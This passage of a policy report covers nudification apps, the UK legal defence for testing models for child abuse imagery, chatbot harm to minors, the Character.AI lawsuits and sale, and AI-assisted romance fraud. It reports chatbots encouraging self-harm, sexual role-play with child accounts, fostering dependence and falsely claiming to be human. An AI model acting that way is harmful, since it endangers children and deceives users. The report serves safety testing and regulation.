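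But the provider of a Space is usually whoever uploaded it, often under a pseudonym, and a national authority would have to pursue uploaders one at a time. Acting through Hugging Face would be quicker, as eSafety did when it got the company to change its terms on CSAM and material promoting terrorism. That change did not cover sexual images of adults. Because the models are public, an evaluator could test the most downloaded image models without access to any company's secrets and tell Hugging Face which ones undress people on request.

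### Small apps with no address

The typical nudification site is a different problem, because although it is a business with customers and revenue, its owners may be hard to identify and indifferent to a letter from a regulator. On the afternoon the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular sites were still online in the EU, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament and reported by NewsIreland.EU. The site that had gone offline was governed by Estonian law. Together the ten had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. A first-day count cannot show whether the ban will work, but it suggests that few owners were worried about it.

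The fines may not worry them much either. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and, as Jarovsky points out, whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A site with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000, which its owners could regard as a cost of doing business. An authority can also order the system off the market, but this works only if someone obeys the order.

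Regulators have therefore turned to the companies whose services these sites and apps use. Benton (2026), in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, reported that as the ban began, the Commission sent formal requests to Apple, Google and Meta asking how they stop such apps from spreading on their platforms. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* points to other companies regulators could question. It found that of ten leading nudification sites, five used the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, six let visitors log in with a Google account, and one had bought a blue badge from X.

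App stores show both the promise and the limits of this approach. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps in Apple's or Google's stores made specifically for creating nudes, and concluded that the companies had apparently kept them out. Euronews, however, reported more than 705 million downloads of deepfake porn apps. That figure most likely includes general face-swapping and photo-editing apps that can also make nudes. A store can reject an app described as a nudifier from its description alone, but it has to test general apps to find the ones that make nudes. Offlimits also found that a Google search led straight to directories of nudification websites.

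Pressure on a site's operator sometimes works too. In November 2025 eSafety announced that a UK-based company behind several widely used nudification services had withdrawn them from Australia, after the regulator warned it over its lack of safeguards against CSAM. The withdrawal protected Australians from those services unless they used a virtual private network (VPN), but it didn't protect people in other countries. The British government plans to issue guidance requiring internet providers to block sites beyond the reach of the Online Safety Act, but those sites would also keep running everywhere else.

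## Who may lawfully test models for illegal images

Testers can check whether an app will undress adults by using photographs of each other, as the Reuters reporters did with Grok. They can't run the same test for children, because no child can volunteer and making or possessing CSAM is a crime in the UK, whether it is photographed or AI-generated. A tester who prompts an image model for CSAM and receives it has shown that the safeguard fails, but may also have committed an offence.

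In a November 2025 House of Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson acknowledged that testers could face prosecution for images they created while testing models. Most companies had therefore relied on what AISI called "indirect and imperfect methods" in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

### Testing without making the images

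The indirect methods start with the training data. A developer can leave out websites known to host CSAM, compare the remaining pictures with hashes of known material, and look for images not yet identified with a classifier, a program trained to recognise CSAM. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these checks and their limits. The checks are worth doing because researchers have found CSAM in popular models' training data. But hashes catch only pictures already identified, and classifiers make mistakes. Nobody yet knows whether removing 99.9% of the material would stop a model from learning to produce more.

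A model may not need any CSAM in its training data, because it can combine things it learned separately, such as adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this with harmless subjects. They trained image models on pictures of blonde people and separate pictures of people in glasses, and the models then produced blonde people in glasses, although the training data contained none. Kale and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cretu and colleagues, who used glasses to stand in for nudity. After 94% of the pictures of children were removed from the training data, the models could still produce a child wearing glasses. Developers can respond by filtering out adult pornography as well, but that filter will also miss some pictures.

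Some developers use harmless stand-ins to test finished models too, while others avoid this kind of testing. A stand-in can show whether a type of safeguard works, but not how often a particular product would fail if somebody asked it for CSAM. Measuring a rare failure takes thousands of attempts, and an evaluator cannot safely make even one attempt to generate CSAM. Offenders also help each other get around safeguards, and a tester's invented prompts may look nothing like the ones offenders use.

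A good test result for the original model is weak evidence that altered copies are safe. According to Kale and colleagues, most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, which offenders can retrain at home. AISI accepts that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse. It has published a voluntary protocol with the child safety organisation Thorn for developers and for sites that host other people's models. The protocol, which Thorn (2025) announced on 17 December 2025, covers matters such as monitoring and access controls.

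### The UK testing defence

Parliament has agreed in principle to let some people run the direct test. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect anyone by itself. It lets ministers create a testing defence, a legal protection for authorised people who might otherwise commit an offence by testing whether a model can produce illegal images. The Act and the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, which the Home Office wrote in November 2025, set out the steps:

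1. Ministers draft regulations, consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on anything within their powers.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the regulations.
3. A secretary of state authorises particular testers and can attach conditions, without another vote.
4. A tester prosecuted for one of the listed offences can then use the defence.

The list covers making, possessing and sharing indecent images of children, and possessing a model built to make them. It also includes extreme pornography, fake intimate images of adults, and manuals on abusing children. Lord Hanson wrote in a letter published by UK Parliament that testers would be able to check for advice on grooming, so the defence is useful for testing text chatbots as well as image models. Testers could examine an ordinary model to see what it can produce, or a suspicious one to check whether somebody adapted it for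 abuse.

The defence matters less for images of adults, because a test on a consenting volunteer's photograph would not normally be an offence. The Home Office, however, wrote that the law also blocked companies from testing for these images, or put the companies at significant legal risk.

The Act does not limit who may qualify. In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds CSAM online and gets it removed. According to the Home Office memorandum, ministers could also authorise officials in any government department, which would include AISI. But AISI expects only a "small number" of organisations to be authorised, so the maker of a minor image app is unlikely to qualify in practice.

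AISI is helping the Home Office design the conditions, with advice from industry, charities, police and academics. The conditions are meant to stop illegal material from leaking, limit the testing and protect the wellbeing of the people who have to look at the results. Under the Act, ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorisation and charge fees to cover their costs. They can also make breaching a condition a crime punishable by a fine.

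By early December 2026, more than a year after the November 2025 announcement, ministers did not appear to have published the regulations or authorised anyone to test models. The technology secretary and the home secretary were supposed to share the job of choosing testers, so the abolition of DSIT in July may have slowed the process.

Ofcom appears to have firmer legal protection than the evaluator, although it has less experience of testing models. The Act gives it a separate defence to the new offence of making or possessing a CSAM image-generator, provided it is carrying out its online safety functions, and it needs no authorisation for this. The Home Office's fact sheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, describes this protection as following the Protection of Children Act 1978, the main law on indecent images. The new offence was not yet in force in August. Another defence covers anyone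 acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but a company would have to prove in court that this was its purpose, and few would want to be the first to rely on it.

### The US and the EU

American law permits even less testing. Kale and colleagues explain that reporting hotlines, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, can hold CSAM but cannot generate it. Developers generally cannot hold or generate it. Only law enforcement agencies can lawfully generate it to assess a model, and they may lack the money or expertise. Prompting a model for CSAM is itself illegal, so a tester takes a risk even if the model refuses.

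On this account, the US government's evaluator could not run the test either. British permission would not help an American developer much at home, because it would be a defence only to offences under UK law, so the company would probably have to do the work in Britain. Kale and colleagues want US policymakers to create a secure route for vetted institutions to do this testing, which is roughly what the UK has promised.

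In the EU, who may lawfully test models for illegal images depends largely on national law. A 2011 directive requires member states to punish people who produce or possess CSAM "without right", and it covers realistic generated images. That phrase lets a country allow a defence for scientific or similar work, so the same test could be lawful in one member state and a crime in another. There appears to be no EU-wide scheme for authorising testers.

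The AI Act's new ban complicates this further, because a developer now needs safeguards that demonstrably prevent CSAM, but the most direct way to show that they work may be illegal where its engineers work.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

Campaigners for stricter rules often cite the IWF's figures, which are easy to misread because the charity counts in more than one way. A "report" is a webpage containing at least one confirmed image or video of child sexual abuse, while the larger totals count each image or video separately.

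| What the IWF counted | Latest period | Number | Earlier period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of AI-generated CSAM | January to October 2025 | 426 | January to October 2024 | 199 |
| AI images and videos | January to October 2025 | 5,560 | January to October 2024 | 6,459 |
| Reports with realistic AI-generated CSAM | 2025 | 491 | 2024 | 193 |
| Realistic AI videos | 2025 | 3,443 | 2024 | 13 |
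| AI still images | January to June 2026 | 6,310 | All of 2025 | 4,512 |

The government's announcement of the testing defence led with the figures in the first row, which show that reports more than doubled. It put the figures in the second row, which show a 14% fall in images and videos, in the notes at the bottom. The third row is from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). It covers only realistic material, which probably explains why its figure for all of 2024 is lower than the first row's ten-month figure.

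IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic images and videos for 2025, which is 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose by more than the total, so the number of still images must have fallen, from roughly 7,000 to about 4,500.

Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reported that the IWF had found more images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) points out that this count covers only still images. 2025 was an unusually low year for stills, but the pace has also risen a good deal since 2024. The IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, against about 7,000 in all of 2024.

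All these figures measure what the IWF's analysts found and assessed, and a single discovery can change them. For example, AISI cites one dark web forum where the IWF found 3,512 AI images in one month. The totals also don't show which models made the images, which is what an evaluator choosing what to test would most want to know.

Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the counselling service Childline, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed that a sexual image of themselves was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software. By the end of June, the service had confirmed 268 reports of suspected fakes as CSAM, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery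 of themselves* (2026).

### Permission or duty

The UK law would permit testing but not require it. When ministers announced it, Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but said that "this cannot be optional", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025). She wanted developers to have a duty to use the new defence. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* calls more broadly for a legal requirement that AI products be safe by design.

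Govender has a strong case. A company that applies for authorisation, pays the fee and asks its staff to look at the results probably already takes the problem seriously. Permission to test does not make a company look for weaknesses it would rather not know about. A company may even be worse off in court if its model fails a test, because the result creates a record that the company knew about the weakness.

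Ministers have resisted general compulsory testing of advanced models. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He warned that if Britain regulated alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas. That is a serious worry about a broad testing regime, but a weaker one about a single test for CSAM, because few companies would want to tell the public that they had left the UK to avoid it.

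The stronger objections to a duty to test concern who it would cover. It would not reach the anonymous people who retrain open-weight models, and those models are the source of most of the material. If it applied to every developer, it would expose more staff to illegal images, including at companies whose products carry little risk. A text-only recipe chatbot, for example, does not need the same test as an app that edits photographs of people.

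Parliament cannot sensibly require companies to run a test that could still get them prosecuted, so the regulations have to come first. Ministers could then apply the requirement first to developers whose models make realistic pictures of people, and let small companies hire an authorised tester instead of setting up their own secure laboratory.

### Who should hold the results

A successful attack on a model leaves behind illegal images, the prompts that produced them and an estimate of how often the safeguard fails. Giving all three to one body would be a mistake.

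The images should go to as few people as possible. If anyone has to keep them, the Internet Watch Foundation is the obvious choice, since its analysts already handle such material under strict controls. It is less suited to judging whether a developer has done enough, because technology companies help fund it through membership fees.

The prompts are instructions for committing a crime, but the developer needs them to fix the model. AISI has experience keeping dangerous findings secret, and could check whether the same prompts work on other companies' models. It would first need to extend its criminal misuse tests beyond text, and it could not force any developer to act on its findings.

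Ofcom can make the most use of the failure rate because it can order changes, at least where a service falls under the Online Safety Act. But while testing is voluntary, developers may not take part if every failure is reported directly to a body that can fine them. A reasonable compromise would be for AISI to hold the technical results, give the developer a deadline for fixing a serious weakness, and tell Ofcom if the developer misses it. If testing became compulsory, it would no longer depend on developers' willingness, and Ofcom could receive the failure rates directly. Ministers could probably arrange either version through the conditions they attach to each authorisation.

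## Chatbot harm to minors

Testing a chatbot for harm to children is legally much easier than testing an image model for CSAM. An adult can open an account as a thirteen-year-old, type what a child that age might type and read the replies, generally without risking prosecution. Working out why a conversation went wrong is harder, and the cause largely determines which public body could have noticed the problem.

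### Four harms and their causes

When a chatbot encourages self-harm, the fault often lies in the model. Developers train models to discourage self-harm and suggest a helpline, but this training can become less effective as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones. A user who mentioned suicide might get a helpline number at first and a harmful answer many messages later. An evaluator could find this fault before release, but only by holding long conversations with the model, because a fixed list of questions would miss it.

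A chatbot company may see signs of harm in its own logs. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its systems flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm content and that the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If the parents are right, OpenAI's systems detected the self-harm content, but the company had not built its product to act on it. Testing the model alone would not have revealed that failure.

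Sexual role-play is different because companies can generally sell it to the many adults who want it, and a model that writes it may be working as intended. The harm to children comes mainly from weak age checks and from what companies choose to allow. In the British government's consultation response, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports that 32% of children told the charity Internet Matters they had got past an age check. The most common method was a fake birthdate.

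An online safety regulator can examine age checks directly. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the age checks of Novi, a companion service with 100,000 to 300,000 monthly UK users, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Company policy is harder for outsiders to see. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages. An outsider who received a romantic or sensual reply while testing the chatbot as a child would probably have thought the safeguards had failed.

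Emotional dependence comes mostly from product design. A lonely fourteen-year-old may become dependent on a chatbot even if none of its replies breaks a rule. The company decides whether the chatbot has a human name, remembers what she tells it and messages her when she has been away. The best evidence of dependence is in usage records, which regulators can often demand, such as how many hours she spends talking to the chatbot and whether she uses it in the middle of the night.

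Dangerous advice, such as advice about drugs or extreme diets, is the easiest of these harms for an evaluator to test, because a single reply can do damage. In 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate wrote 60 prompts for ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, using the personas of three thirteen-year-olds. They also sent the prompts repeatedly through the API and judged 53% of 1,200 replies harmful. But API requests do not come from a child's account, so this figure is a better measure of the model's refusals than of ChatGPT's responses to users identified as thirteen.

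Product design contributes to bad advice when a chatbot poses as a therapist or doctor. In the UK, this may bring in a third kind of body, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which can act against chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. On services where users write the characters, another teenager may have written the claim, which makes it less clear whom the agency should pursue.

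### Tests with simulated children

In a study published in JAMA Network Open in October 2025, Brewster and colleagues posed as adolescents and presented 25 chatbots with emergencies involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately 83% of the time, compared with 22% for companion chatbots. The gap suggests that a persona and the instructions behind it can undo much of a model's safety training, although the companion apps may also run on weaker models. An evaluator could isolate the persona's effect by testing the same model with and without it.

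ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, two American campaign groups, tested longer conversations. In 2025 their adult researchers spent 50 hours talking to characters on Character.AI, a companion service, through accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes:

| Type of interaction | Number |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
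| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

These results are strong evidence that the safeguards on children's accounts were poor, but weak evidence of what an average child would encounter, because the researchers chose the characters, steered the conversations and decided what counted as harmful. The groups also had no matching conversations from adult accounts, so they could not tell whether the company treated children differently.

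Both studies used simulated children, so they measure exposure and cannot show that chatbots cause self-harm or dependence. A large trial by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) followed real people, but only adults. The 981 participants used ChatGPT daily for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

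Participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people by the end of the study. But they chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. The study also assigned participants different types of conversation, which gives better evidence of cause. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence, compared with open-ended ones. This result gives regulators little support for assuming that intimate topics are the main danger.

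Researchers cannot ethically assign vulnerable teenagers to use a companion chatbot, but they can study causal effects by following children before and after new restrictions take effect. The British government's response describes such studies for the coming ban on social media for under-16s, with funding from the Wellcome Trust and tens of thousands of teenage participants. For chatbots, it specifically mentions only surveys of attitudes. This looks like a missed opportunity, given how little anyone knows about chatbots' effects on children.

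Ofcom is testing chatbots with fictional teenage and adult accounts, which could at least help distinguish between causes of harm to children. If Ofcom sends both kinds of account the same prompts and only the adult account gets sexual role-play, then the filter for children works and the remaining question is how easily a child can register as an adult. If both get it, the company is not using the age it has been given. Ofcom has not said how long its conversations will be, and it would learn little about self-harm or dependence from short ones.

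### How many children use chatbots

Children have taken up chatbots faster than adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) gives more of Ofcom's results. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September. Of the children who used the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Among those chatbot users, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to.

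Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81% of children aged 11 to 17 and 64% of adults used AI chatbots, and that 35% of the child users did so daily. The exact age range for the 81% figure is uncertain.

Nine per cent of 81% is about 7%, or roughly one in 14 children online. This is not a count of children at risk. It includes some who will have enjoyed an imaginary conversation with no ill effects, and it misses others who will have started with a maths problem and ended up asking why a friend had stopped speaking to them, but did not describe that as company. The survey relies on children's reports of their own behaviour and cannot show whether chatbots harmed them.

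Real conversations would show more, but researchers rarely get complete ones. Children of the Digital Age describes a separate study of young people's chats in which the researchers could read the young people's messages but not the replies.

### Five governments' responses

The UK has made the broadest promises. In June 2026 the government said it would keep under-18s off chatbot services that mainly offer sexual content, and stop other chatbots from offering children features for sexual role-play. In July it said it would also require breaks for all users under 18, with an expert panel to advise on their length and frequency. It also promised action on harmful mental health advice, which could include banning children from particular services. Chatbots typically used for business or customer service will be exempt.

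None of this was in force by early December. Ministers planned to put the first regulations to Parliament by the end of 2026, but those cover only the social media ban, and the July response allowed up to a year for the rest. The change of prime minister doesn't seem to have altered the plan, since the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated on 18 September, still includes compulsory breaks. According to the government, the Online Safety Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most, so Ofcom has some powers over them.

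Compulsory breaks are a modest remedy for dependence. They limit the length of one sitting, but if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, a child can resume the relationship ten minutes later. Breaks could help reduce self-harm if safeguards that weaken during a long conversation recover when a new one begins. An evaluator could test this before ministers decide how long the breaks should be.

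The rules also depend on knowing who is under 18. Griffiths (2026), who runs online safety at Ofcom, told the government in June that companies had fewer ways to check for age 16 than for 18. Credit card checks, for instance, work only at 18. The chatbot rules should therefore be easier to enforce in this respect than the social media ban. Griffiths also asked for the regulations to be as clear and specific as possible and warned that Ofcom would need more resources.

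Australia arguably banned sexualised chatbots for under-18s before Britain, although Liz Kendall, then UK technology secretary, wrote that Britain would be the first country to do so. Since 9 March 2026, codes registered by the eSafety Commissioner have required companion chatbots to check users' ages before allowing sexual conversations, and to keep children from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Companies that don't comply risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In October 2025, eSafety also ordered four companion services, including Character.AI, to explain how they protected children. The codes regulate kinds of content, so they do little about children becoming too attached to a chatbot as a friend.

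The US Federal Trade Commission has asked the questions most relevant to dependence. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, enforce age limits, and test for harm to children before and after release. The orders are part of a study, not a case against any of the companies. The answers should include results that no outside tester has seen. As of early December 2026, the commission does not appear to have published its findings.

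California's companion chatbot law requires companies to publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest taking a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging the child to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The knowledge requirement weakens the protections for minors because a company that never asks for a user's age may have fewer duties than one that does, although a court could refuse to excuse deliberate ignorance.

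Italy acted first, using data protection law. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because Replika had no age checks. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and found that the age checks the company had since added were inadequate. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model, but does not appear to have announced the outcome. Data protection law avoids the gap in the UK's Online Safety Act, but it gives the authority no direct way to make a chatbot respond better to a suicidal teenager, for example.

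| Response | Self-harm | Sexual role-play | Dependence | Dangerous advice | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK decisions | Existing duties, for chatbots the Act covers | Barred for under-18s | Compulsory breaks | Action promised | Regulations not yet made |
| Australian codes | Covered | Age checks | Not directly | Eating disorders and self-harm | In force |
| FTC inquiry | Questions only | Questions only | Questions only | Questions only | No findings published |
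| California law | Crisis procedure | Limits for known minors | Reminders every three hours | Little beyond the crisis procedure | In force |
| Italy and Replika | Not directly | Through age checks | Raised as a risk to vulnerable users | Not directly | Fine imposed; second inquiry unresolved |

### Character.AI from lawsuit to auction

Former Google researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021. Users invent characters and publish them for others to talk to. The company trained models, ran the app and hosted the characters, so it could have acted at both the model stage and the service stage.

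Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Lawmakers tend to treat these three harms separately, but a tester who looked for only one of them would have misunderstood the conversations.

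In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The case never reached a trial, which might have made the company's internal records public. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, agreed in principle to settle this and other families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

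Several state attorneys general began investigating after Garcia sued. On 8 January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called the first chatbot harm case by a state. Kentucky accused the company of lacking meaningful age checks and effective chat filters, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a character that had allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor.

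The company had already made its largest change in late 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with characters. It described this step as more conservative than its competitors' measures. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the attorneys general objected that the restriction reached only users whom the company correctly identified as minors, that it did not cover a feature called Stories, and that a new owner could reverse it.

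Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits. Two days later, 40 attorneys general notified the court of nine conditions for any buyer. These included age checks that don't rely on a declared birthdate, the removal of characters posing as therapists or doctors, and a chance for users to delete their data before the sale. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company's 48-page draft contract for bidders contained none of the nine. The states and the company had tried and failed to negotiate terms before the bankruptcy.

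In late November a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed a plan to sell the platform with the records of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The records included sexual conversations, conversations with "therapist" characters about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and IP addresses. According to Duncan (2026), writing for Oregon's justice department in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, the buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete data.

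The states pointed to a line in the privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." American bankruptcy law protects customers' data most strongly when a company has promised not to transfer it. The court may then have to appoint a privacy ombudsman before allowing a sale that breaks the promise. Bot Mutiny argues that Character.AI's policy made no such promise and allowed transfers. Both readings may be correct, because a company can promise not to sell personal data separately while reserving the right to transfer it with the whole business, a distinction few fourteen-year-olds would have noticed.

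Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the lead bidder when the LLC had existed for one day, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The company later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bidder. On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs the winner, with a bid of more than $32 million for the platform. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

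Under the announced terms, adults' chats transfer with the platform so that adults can keep using it, but the accounts and data of under-18s do not. This is a real concession, but it depends on the same age records that the states consider unreliable. A twelve-year-old who claimed to be 20 is recorded as an adult, so her chats would go to the buyer. The sale still needed the court's approval, and hearings were scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

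### What a test could have found

Character.AI launched publicly in September 2022, 14 months before the first government evaluator was founded, so none could have examined it before launch. Even now, an evaluator might pass over such a company because its models are not among the most capable.

| Finding | How it came to light | Could a test before release have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot would have sexual conversations with a user who seemed to be a child | Lawsuits, then campaigners' tests | Yes, in an afternoon |
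| Characters claimed to be doctors or therapists | State investigations | Partly; users had not yet written most of the characters |
| A boy became dependent over several months | His family's lawsuit | No, though a long test could have shown the chatbot encouraging it |
| More than 2.1 million US accounts had a declared age under 18 | Company records cited in Kentucky's complaint | No |
| The company assigned risk scores to users it had flagged | The dispute over the sale | No |

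The risk scores suggest that the company could identify some of the users in trouble, but only its internal records can show what it did for them.

Testing also has to continue after launch because users keep adding characters. In November 2026 the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked several companion chatbots whether they were human. Phillips reported in *The Ticker Tape* that a character on Character.AI replied, "Yes, I am," and that an Oscar Wilde character also claimed to be "quite human". A few chats cannot show how common such answers are, and an adult is unlikely to believe that she is talking to Oscar Wilde. But the check took a few minutes and needed no legal powers, and either an online safety regulator or a public model evaluator could run thousands like it.

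The best evidence about children and long conversations is Character.AI's chat archive. The company stores every exchange, and its users talk to characters for weeks or months, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The announcement of the sale does not explain what will happen to children's chats that are not sold. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy but could destroy the record of what the chatbots said to them. The court could instead order the company to preserve the chats relevant to Kentucky's case under strict controls, let families ask for copies, and delete the rest.

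## Fraud carried out with AI models

Some of the features that can make a companion chatbot bad for a lonely teenager would also be useful to a romance scammer. The chatbot is available all day, remembers what people confide and asks how they slept. Criminal gangs now make thousands of workers keep up such conversations with victims, and a language model could do much of this work.

### From a wrong number to a bank transfer

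In a hypothetical case, a 67-year-old widow gets a text message addressed to someone called Anna. She replies that it has reached the wrong number, and the sender apologises and keeps chatting. They move to WhatsApp and talk every day for six weeks, including twice by phone. He mentions an investment site that he says has done well for him. She recognises the name from an advert in which a television presenter recommends it. She transfers £20,000 to the account he gives her. A language model wrote most of his messages, and other programs generated his voice and the video of the presenter.

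Some romance scam operations already use AI for part of their work. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from operations in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. These workers find victims and win their trust, then hand them to senior scammers who take the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI, between late 2024 and 2025, reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies from a victim's pasted chat history. Nobody described a fully automated scam. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model.

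In each country, several public bodies share responsibility for the widow's case, and some of them cover more than one step.

| Step | UK | US | Australia | Singapore | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes or speaks | AI Security Institute, without powers | CAISI (now CAISSI), by agreement; FTC if a company breaks consumer law | AI Safety Institute, without powers | AI Safety Institute, without powers | Test results; developers' account records and prompts |
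| Text or phone call | Ofcom | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Australian Communications and Media Authority | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Blocked calls and texts; the route a call took |
| Profile or advert | Ofcom | FTC, with little power over users' posts | Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) | Police, under the Online Criminal Harms Act | Who opened the account or paid for the advert |
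| Bank transfer | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Payment Systems Regulator | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and banking regulators | Australian Securities and Investments Commission | Monetary Authority of Singapore | Payments, receiving accounts, refund claims |
| Victim's report | City of London Police | FBI | National Anti-Scam Centre, part of the ACCC | Singapore Police Force | What victims noticed and lost |

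Companies hold most of this evidence, but the regulator for each step can usually demand it.

The telecoms regulators have done most about calls and texts that impersonate organisations. In 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the US law on automated calls, so callers generally need consent to use them. On 1 July 2026 Australia brought in new rules on the names that organisations display in place of a number in text messages (Darko, 2026, *Finally! Text Scammers Just Lost Their Biggest Weapon in Australia*). The widow's scammer would get past both sets of rules, because he texts from an ordinary number and calls her only after she has agreed to talk.

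The longest part of the scam is also the hardest to see. Gressel and colleagues found that scam workers move promising victims to encrypted apps, partly to escape the social networks' checks. For six weeks, the phone company, the social network and the bank know almost nothing about the scammer messaging the widow. If he uses a hosted chatbot, which runs on the developer's own computers, the developer may be the only company with a copy of the conversation.

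### Whether people fall for AI-written messages and voices

The phone calls would probably not have made the widow suspicious. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to listen to 20 recordings each and mark any parts that sounded fake. The recordings included real speech, fully synthetic speech and real speech with synthetic parts spliced in. On the fully synthetic recordings, listeners did worse than chance, although they were looking for fakes and had unlimited time. They rated the sound of real and synthetic voices differently, so they seem to have heard a difference without recognising what it meant. All the speakers were strangers, so the experiment can't show whether a mother would notice a copy of her son's voice. She knows his voice well, but she might hear the copy only in a panic.

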